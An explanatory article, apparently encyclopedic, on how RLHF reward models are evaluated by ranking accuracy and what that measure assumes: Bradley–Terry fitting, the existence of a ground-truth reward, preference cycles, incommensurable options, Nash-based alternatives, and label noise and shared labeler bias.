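# Ground-truth reward and human preference labels in RLHF: what ranking accuracy presupposes

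## What does ranking accuracy measure, and against what?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It is best known for its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rule for what makes an answer helpful is hard to write down, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many thousands of these picks to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can score any response to any prompt. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly, so their quality depends heavily on how good the scores are.

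Researchers mostly check a reward model's scores with *ranking accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the model puts in the right order. In theory, a *ground-truth reward* determines the right order. This is an assumed function that scores each response by how good it really is. Nobody can observe such a function, so researchers use recorded choices between responses instead, and a published accuracy is usually the rate at which the model agrees with those choices.

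### How RLHF works

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of an artificial agent's behavior and marked one clip as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The data excluded pairs marked impossible to compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and describes it as a way to teach style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

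Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, then collect comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair gives a *preference label*, a record that a labeler chose one response over another.

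Next, the developers fit the reward model. The InstructGPT team took a language model, removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and had the network output a single number. Training adjusts the network until the response the labeler chose tends to get a higher number than the one the labeler rejected.

The last step is to train the language model itself, called the *policy* in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a *policy gradient* algorithm raises the probability of responses with above-average scores. No one compares responses during this step, so the reward model's scores are the only information the policy gets about what the labelers preferred, though developers can collect new comparisons afterwards.

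Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training maximizes, averaged over prompts $x$, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \cdot \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is a response, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this step. The first term is the average score of the current policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over the current policy's responses. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

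Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit the damage from optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model. The protection it gives varies a lot. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a $\lambda$ of 0.001 and remarks that a penalty this small "might actually be wholly unnecessary". In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) set $\lambda$ to zero in all their policy gradient experiments. When the penalty is weak, little besides the reward model constrains the policy.

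### From choices to scores

A choice between two responses is not a number, so fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a labeler chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend on the two rewards in this way:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

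When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The training loss follows directly. For each label, take the probability that the formula gives to the choice the labeler made, and penalize the reward model by the negative logarithm of that probability. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

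$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The loss therefore depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction, whereas accuracy, as defined below, depends only on the direction.

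Both formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no probability, so the loss does not determine an absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose one, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends a modest reading of Bradley–Terry as a local approximation. On this reading, the reward stands for whatever features of a response the labeler was going by, on the kind of responses in the sample, without assuming that human values are literally a single number. A more ambitious reading is that the labels reflect a ground-truth reward that encodes the traits developers want, and that the reward model estimates it. The fitting mathematics is the same on both readings, but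 the meaning of high accuracy differs. On the modest reading, it means that the reward model can predict these labelers' choices on responses like these, while concluding that the model can identify the better response requires the ambitious reading.

### Two definitions of accuracy

The research literature contains a definition to match each reading, sometimes from overlapping groups of researchers in the same year. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues define accuracy against the ground-truth reward $r_{\text{G}}$. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses,

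$$\text{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\text{RM}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\text{RM}}(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_{\text{G}}(x,y) - r_{\text{G}}(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The *true accuracy* of the reward model is the share of drawn pairs for which the difference between the two rewards has the same sign under the reward model as under the ground truth.

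A few months later Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used a definition that needs only labeled data. For a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of prompts with chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal{S}}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{S}} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big)$$

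This gives *measured accuracy*: the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with half credit for a tie. (A trained policy has a ranking accuracy of its own, which depends on the probabilities it gives to the two responses. That is a separate quantity.)

The second formula no longer contains the ground-truth reward. Computing true accuracy on a pair requires the sign of $r_{\text{G}}(x,y) - r_{\text{G}}(x,y')$, but the dataset records only that somebody chose $y$. Putting $y$ in the "chosen" slot therefore assumes that the sign is positive.

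*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy using test examples in which the preferred response has a strictly higher ground-truth reward than the others. It also explains that the metric became popular largely because it requires only labels that people can supply, not direct access to the ground truth. A dataset labelled by people meets the paper's definition only if none of its labels is wrong.

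The two definitions also differ, to a lesser extent, in how they handle ties. Only the sign-based definition allows two responses to be equally good, since the sign of zero is zero. Evaluators who use labels tend to discard tied pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) computed accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and excluded every vote for a tie. The discarded pairs presumably include many of the closest calls, so the remaining pairs are probably somewhat easier to rank than a random sample.

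### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with ground-truth rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A reward model scores them 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores reverse B and C but order the other five pairs correctly. The table lists the higher response in each of the six pairs, along with two sets of labels that each contain one mistake.

| Pair | Ground-truth reward | Reward model | Labels with A–B flipped | Labels with B–C flipped |
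|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | A | B | A |
| A–C | A | A | A | A |
| A–D | A | A | A | A |
| B–C | B | C | B | C |
| B–D | B | B | B | B |
| C–D | C | C | C | C |
| Agreement with the reward model | 5/6 | | 4/6 | 6/6 |

The reward model's true accuracy is 5/6. A single wrong label can make the same model's measured accuracy lower or higher than that. If the labeler mislabels A and B, a pair the reward model orders correctly, measured accuracy falls to 4/6. If the labeler mislabels B and C, which the reward model also gets wrong, measured accuracy rises to 6/6.

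When neither the ground truth nor the reward model has ties, measured accuracy equals true accuracy, minus the share of pairs where only the label is wrong, plus the share where the label and the reward model are both wrong. The gap between the two accuracies therefore can't exceed the share of wrong labels, and its direction depends on whether the reward model is more often right or wrong on the mislabeled pairs. Because a reward model learns from labels, it will tend to learn a mistake that labelers make repeatedly, and that mistake will then be scored as correct on test labels from the same people.

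Nor are slips like these far-fetched. If the labeler followed the Bradley–Terry formula with exactly these ground-truth rewards, the label on A and B would come out wrong 43% of the time and the label on B and C 45% of the time. (These rates depend on the scale. With all the rewards multiplied by ten, they would be about 5% and 12%.)

The format of the test also changes the score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one chosen and three rejected responses per prompt and counts a success only when the chosen one scores highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% with two responses. If A is the chosen response, the reward model in the example passes this test, because swapping B and C doesn't affect the result.

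### Measured accuracy in practice

Reward models' ranking accuracy is often well below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and the choices of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model was about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as a second labeler would have been. These percentages don't show whether it was also good at finding the better response.

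More recent figures vary widely. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs where a human vote had a clear winner. A publicly available model matched the vote on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of math pairs, while a proprietary one matched it on 74% and 88%. The samples are small, with 195 coding pairs and 120 math pairs, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the models is large in both subjects.

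### Why the field adopted the metric

An alternative to ranking accuracy is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but also "prohibitively expensive", since every candidate needs a full training run and an evaluation. Wen and colleagues add that the result is hard to interpret. If the policy behaves badly, testing it can't show whether the reward model or the optimization is at fault. Ranking accuracy needs no training run. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher.

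Ranking accuracy is a sensible measure of a reward model. If the model and the ground truth order most pairs of responses the same way, training the policy toward higher scores should usually lead to better responses.

Researchers relied on accuracy before there were any benchmarks for it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used accuracy to decide which labels to keep. Dropping the labels that people had given with low confidence generally made the reward model less accurate, so it was better to keep them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first common benchmark, partly because the existing test sets came from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among labelers was known to cap accuracy at around 60 to 70%. RewardBench instead uses pairs of responses with a checkable reason for preferring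 one, such as a bug in the other.

Recent papers still report ranking accuracy. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026), a benchmark for legal questions, uses pairwise accuracy as its primary metric. *RightDiff* (2026), which proposes a new method for training reward models, reports accuracy on RewardBench and a similar benchmark before discussing the resulting policies.

### What has to be true for the number to mean something

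Ranking accuracy measures how often a reward model's rankings match a set of preference labels. We need four assumptions to infer from it that training a policy with this reward model will improve the policy's responses.

1. A ground-truth reward exists, and it puts all the responses to a prompt in order. Without one, the second sign in the definition of true accuracy has no value, and there is nothing for measured accuracy to estimate. RLHF research typically posits such a reward at the outset: Razin and colleagues introduce theirs as an unknown function that encodes "at least some aspects of" human preferences.

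2. Labels track that reward. They need not be perfect. But a labeler's choice has to point to the better response often enough, and the labeler's mistakes have to be different enough from the reward model's, for measured accuracy to stay close to true accuracy.

3. The order of the responses is what matters. A reward model that scored A, B, C and D at 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would have a true accuracy of 6/6, the same as the ground-truth reward itself, although it barely separates the best response from the worst. Accuracy also gives every misordered pair the same weight, and Shang and colleagues object to this on the ground that some errors do much more harm in training than others.

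4. The tested pairs are the ones that matter. The sign-based definition makes accuracy relative to a distribution over pairs, so a reward model has as many accuracies as there are ways of choosing pairs. During training it scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and benchmark pairs usually come from elsewhere. The choice of pairs can move the number a great deal. The open reward model with the best overall score in the RewardBench paper got 97% of the ordinary chat pairs right, 77% of the chat pairs that the benchmark's designers had picked to be hard, and 74% on the older preference test sets.

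## Is there a reward function that puts all outputs in order?

A ground-truth reward gives every response to a prompt a number, which ranks the responses from worst to best, with ties allowed. People's preferences can fit such a reward only if they meet two conditions from decision theory. *Completeness* means that for any two responses, either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

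For a finite set of responses, completeness and transitivity are enough. If each response's score is the number of others it is better than, the scores reproduce the order. The four responses in the earlier example would get 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give the same ranking as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

Labels for the same pair can differ, so researchers restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses one of the least demanding versions. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies this because it gives each response one score, and the response with the higher score wins more than half the time.

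### Bradley–Terry needs more than an order

Bradley–Terry also restricts how often each response wins. It sets the reward gap between two responses equal to the *log-odds* of choosing the first, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being chosen to the other's. For any responses A, B and C, the reward gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the log-odds must add up in the same way.

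Suppose labelers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each percentage corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and the model predicts that labelers choose A over C about 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, many reward functions still rank the responses in the clear order A, B, C, but none produces all three percentages under the model.

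Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general rule. A Bradley–Terry reward fits a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if, around every closed loop of responses $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ (with $y_{K+1} = y_1$),

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{P(y_k \succ y_{k+1})}{P(y_{k+1} \succ y_k)} = 0$$

In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the test fails.

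This failure can change the ranking of outputs, so it can affect ranking accuracy even though that measure ignores the size of gaps. Developers fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, and when the log-odds don't add up, no reward can match every preference rate exactly. Xing constructs a case in which the best fit reverses a pair. Labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaws are easy to spot next to B. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C. Yet if the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted reward puts B above A, because it follows the average win rate (the Borda count of voting theory), which is 64% for B and 60% for A. The reward model would match two of the three majorities, although a reward that ranked the outputs A, B, C would match all three.

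Real votes fail the additivity test too, by a small margin. Xing took 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes with a clear winner, covering 32 language models, and measured the share of the pattern in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. It was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a vote can carry at most one bit. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

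Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, traced some of the misfit to comparisons between related models. Using a log of 1.8 million Arena votes, they compared how often related models beat each other with the rates their scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which would raise a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Choice theorists have long expected this. Two near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins fairly reliably, while a comparison between very different options depends more on taste. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

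Both studies score language models by pooling votes over many prompts and people, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore offer the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis. It is plausible because preference datasets mix pairs sampled from a single policy, which are often nearly identical, with pairs from different models.

Passing the additivity test doesn't always reveal much about people's preferences either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward exists whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. A developer can do this by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. Regardless of what people prefer, the reward that fits such data is the logarithm of the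 ratio of the strong model's probability of writing a response to the weak model's.

### Three consistent labelers, one circular majority

Transitivity can fail for a group even when every member is consistent. For example, one labeler might rank three responses A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B.

| Pair | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
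| B–C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| A–C | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Social choice theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*. A reward that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Any reward without ties matches one or two of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 67% against the majority labels, or 5/9 (56%) against the nine individual labels.

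A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't reach even these limits. The three responses have identical win-loss records, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 50%. More data of the same kind wouldn't improve this, because the labels contain no errors. Each labeler's choices fit some reward function perfectly, but no single reward function fits the group's choices.

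*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, if no pair of responses splits the labelers exactly in half, a reward that captures the majority's preferences exists if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward captures the majority's preferences if, whenever more than half of the labelers prefer one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. This definition is deliberately weak, since it ignores the size of the majority and doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. Exact splits can't occur when an odd number of labelers each give a strict ranking.

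The absence of cycles is sufficient because it guarantees that one response beats all the others. If none did, every response would lose to some other one, and following the losses from response to response would eventually lead back to an earlier one, forming a cycle. We can then give the winning response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be reduced to cycles of three in the same way.

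### How common are cycles?

With three responses, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings, and about 6% produced a cycle. When three labelers each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

With many responses, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove that for $n$ responses and at least three labelers,

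$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They prove this first for labelers who independently choose rankings uniformly at random, an assumption known as *impartial culture*. They then extend it to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a weight and a labeler fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of labelers.

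The theorem in Liu and colleagues' paper supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\ln \lambda$, so that reward represents the population as a whole exactly. The cycles come from sampling a small panel, whose preferences among some group of three responses will be circular by chance if there are enough responses. If the weights differ, adding labelers makes any particular cycle less likely.

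A single cycle also reduces accuracy only slightly. One hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. If only one group of three is circular and everything else is in order, the best reward still gets 4,949 pairs right. Under impartial culture with three labelers, the expected share of groups of three that are circular stays at 5.6% however many responses there are, even though the chance of finding at least one approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Impartial culture also makes labelers disagree far more than they would when comparing a correct proof with a page of nonsense.

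A population can still have real cycles, as it would if a third of all people held each of the three rankings in the table. There is little evidence that this happens with chatbot responses. Researchers usually construct cycles themselves to test new methods. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, takes responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and picks three that form a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality. Such data show how cycles could arise if people changed criteria from pair to pair, but don't show that this happens.

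*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cycles in existing benchmark results, treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. It finds at least one cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The search tried every combination of three measures and counted a subject if it found a single cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, not that they are frequent. A single language model's repeated choices can also seem circular. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the model may then be switching between several orderings, each of them consistent. This matters for datasets labelled by language models.

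Most statistical tests assume transitivity and look for violations, but Toyoda points out that finding none may only mean that there were too few data. Toyoda's own test accepts transitivity only if the data rule out a violation. Its simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons of each pair. The way developers collect labels can also hide cycles. The InstructGPT labelers ranked several responses at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so each labeler's choices looked transitive even if comparing the responses pair by pair would have revealed a cycle.

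### Responses that are neither better, worse nor equal

Completeness can fail for a single labeler who isn't confused and never changes criteria. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. Philosophers call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

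The *small-improvement test* can show that two options aren't equally good even when a labeler prefers neither. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a first novel. Response A is blunt and thorough, response B is kinder but less thorough, and the labeler thinks neither is better. A+ is A with one small mistake fixed, and the labeler prefers it to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B too. But the labeler may still have no preference between A+ and B, since fixing one mistake doesn't settle how much thoroughness is worth in kindness. In that case, A and B weren't equally good. No single score can represent these preferences, because if r(A) = r(B) and r(A+) > r(A), then r(A+) > r(B).

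If a labeling form requires a choice, a labeler who can't rank two outputs still has to pick one, and the dataset records that pick in the same way as a confident preference. An "impossible to compare" option, like the one in the early work on robots and Atari games, would separate outputs that can't be ranked from those that are equally good, whereas a tie button would not.

Repeated choices can reveal the problem indirectly. Suppose labelers choose A+ over A 90% of the time but split evenly between B and each of the other two. The log-odds for the three pairs are 2.2, 0 and 0, so they fail the additivity test. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would place B halfway between A and A+. It would predict that A+ beats B 64% of the time, when labelers split evenly, and that A+ beats A only 76% of the time, when labelers chose it 90% of the time.

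Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern between related models on Chatbot Arena, where voters judged near-copies more decisively than the models' scores imply. This doesn't prove incommensurability, because differences in taste between voters would also produce the pattern.

Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. Wang calls this a minority view and rejects it, arguing that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could predict all the consequences. If the minority is right, a complete ground-truth reward may exist. The dispute makes little practical difference to ranking accuracy, because the labels on such pairs are close to coin flips either way. If a fifth of the test pairs were like this, even a reward model that got all the remaining pairs right would average about 90%.

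*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and concludes that utility functions can at best approximate people's preferences. One alternative it lists is a reward with several components, such as one number for thoroughness and one for kindness. With that reward, A+ beats A because it is at least as good on both components and better on one, but neither beats B.

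But a reward like this leaves too many pairs unranked. Wang notes that people can easily rank many pairs in which each option is better on some dimension. For example, a slightly kinder response that gives dangerously wrong medical advice is clearly worse than a correct one. To rank that pair, a developer has to decide how to weigh kindness against correctness, a judgment the extra components were meant to avoid.

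### Where an order exists, or nearly does

These objections are much weaker for tasks with a correct answer. If a math answer is either right or wrong, a reward of 1 or 0 gives a complete and transitive order, and disagreement among labelers is error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward is suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. But correctness alone leaves all the correct answers tied, and developers rely on human preferences mostly for qualities that a checker can't score, such as tone and clarity, where the order is less secure.

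Another reply is that an approximate order may be good enough. A policy needs a signal that usually favors better responses, and a reward can provide one even if preferences are circular in a few groups of three responses. The small misfit in the Arena votes is consistent with this view.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) is less encouraging. It examined groups of three language models in which a majority preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether a Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order. The ranking kept the order in 77% of the groups on Chatbot Arena data and in 57% in a smaller, more controlled evaluation. Some of these failures may reflect noise in closely contested pairs rather than cycles. All of this evidence concerns whole language models. Checking whether individual responses have an approximate order would require many labels on every pair among several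 responses to the same prompt.

### Training on pairwise preferences

It is also possible to do without a scalar reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model* that reads a prompt and two responses together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Because it never gives a response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

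$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

In the three-labeler cycle, a policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers C. The equilibrium policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time. For example, against a policy that always answers C, it wins a third of the time when it gives A, two-thirds when it gives B and half when it gives C, for an average of 50%.

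Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also reflects a divided population better. In their example, three types of people in almost equal numbers produce a cycle. If one type becomes slightly rarer, one response gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward, and a policy trained to maximize that reward always produces it. If the same type becomes slightly more common, the policy always produces a different response. The Nash policy gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change only gradually. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response exactly when one response beats every other by majority. Otherwise the policy has to vary its answers. Whether it should is debatable, since each user still gets only one response, chosen partly by chance.

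Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by giving each response a short list of numbers. With two numbers, each response is an arrow on a plane, and it beats any response whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, with each response beating the next. On cyclic test data, the paper's model was nearly perfect, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

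*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that the two-number version failed on data where a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle. With two numbers, a response beats only those whose arrows lie within a half-turn on one side of its own, and no half-turn can contain all three arrows of a cycle. Longer lists of numbers remove this restriction.

Ranking accuracy still applies to a preference model, as the share of pairs in which it predicts the recorded choice. The 67% limit on majority labels no longer applies, because the model can get all three pairs of a cycle right. But this accuracy no longer estimates agreement with a ground-truth reward, because the method doesn't assume that one exists. A predicted 50% could mean that two responses are equally good, that they are incommensurable, or that people are divided.

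There is little evidence yet that dropping the scalar reward produces better policies. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and compared them using another language model, PaLM 2 Large. It judged the best Nash-trained model better than a standard RLHF model about 60% of the time, but several other Nash-trained models did no better than the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding that their method is better, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference, whose quality also affects the results.

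## Do a person's labels track the reward they are taken to reveal?

Even if a ground-truth reward ranks all the responses, preference labels may not reflect that ranking. A labeler can pick the worse response by mistake, because of a bias that other labelers share, or because they couldn't see something important. Sometimes the labeler has no settled preference, and the label mostly reflects passing circumstances. Differences in taste between labelers are a separate problem, so we assume for now that all labelers judge by the same reward.

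### Random error

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy, and suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, whether or not the reward model gets that pair right. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Developers can't observe $e$, but they can estimate it from how often two labelers agree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement rates of 73% for responses to general instructions and 76% for summaries. Two labelers also agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability $e$, then 73% agreement means

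$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives an $e$ of about 16%. A perfect reward model would score only about 84% against such labels.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a reward model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. The 73% figure comes from InstructGPT, whose reward model matched its labelers' choices almost as often (72.4%). On these assumptions, that reward model's true accuracy was about 83%. Random error also makes reward models look more alike than they are. With 16% of labels wrong, a 10-point gap in true accuracy shrinks to a measured gap of about 7 points. Given enough test pairs, the better model still scores higher.

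The 84% ceiling is a best case, because it assumes that labelers are equally likely to err on every pair. If they instead choose at random on 54% of the pairs and never err on the rest, they still agree with each other 73% of the time, but 27% of the labels are wrong and a perfect reward model scores 73%. As long as labelers are right at least half the time on every pair, 73% agreement is consistent with any ceiling between 73% and 84%. The InstructGPT reward model might therefore have been right on about 83% of all pairs, or on nearly every pair that the labelers could judge.

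Collecting several labels for each pair helps distinguish these cases. If the error rate is 16% on every pair, the majority of three labels is wrong about 7% of the time and the majority of five about 3%. On pairs where labelers choose at random, the majority is no more accurate than a single label.

Random labeling errors do little damage to the order that a reward model learns. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in four preference datasets, and reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they would otherwise have reached. Flipping 30% of the labels at random moves every choice rate toward 50% but not past it. If labelers choose A over B 88% of the time, A still wins 65% of the time after the flips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2 to about 0.6.

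In a similar experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) found that swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Which labels were swapped mattered more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The arithmetic above assumes that errors are unrelated to anything the reward model could learn, but real mistakes often follow a pattern.

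### Mistakes that labelers share

Suppose labelers all make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, for example by choosing a longer response when a shorter one is better. A perfect reward model would then have a ranking accuracy of 90% against their labels, lower than the 100% of a model that has learned their bias.

When the labels also contain random error, the problem becomes hard to see. The table compares a perfect reward model with one whose only flaw is the bias. In the last row, labelers start from the biased choice and then randomly reverse 16% of their labels.

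| Errors in the labels | Agreement between two labelers | Perfect reward model | Biased reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias on 10% of pairs | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random error on 16% of pairs | 73% | 84% | 77% |
| Both | 73% | 77% | 84% |

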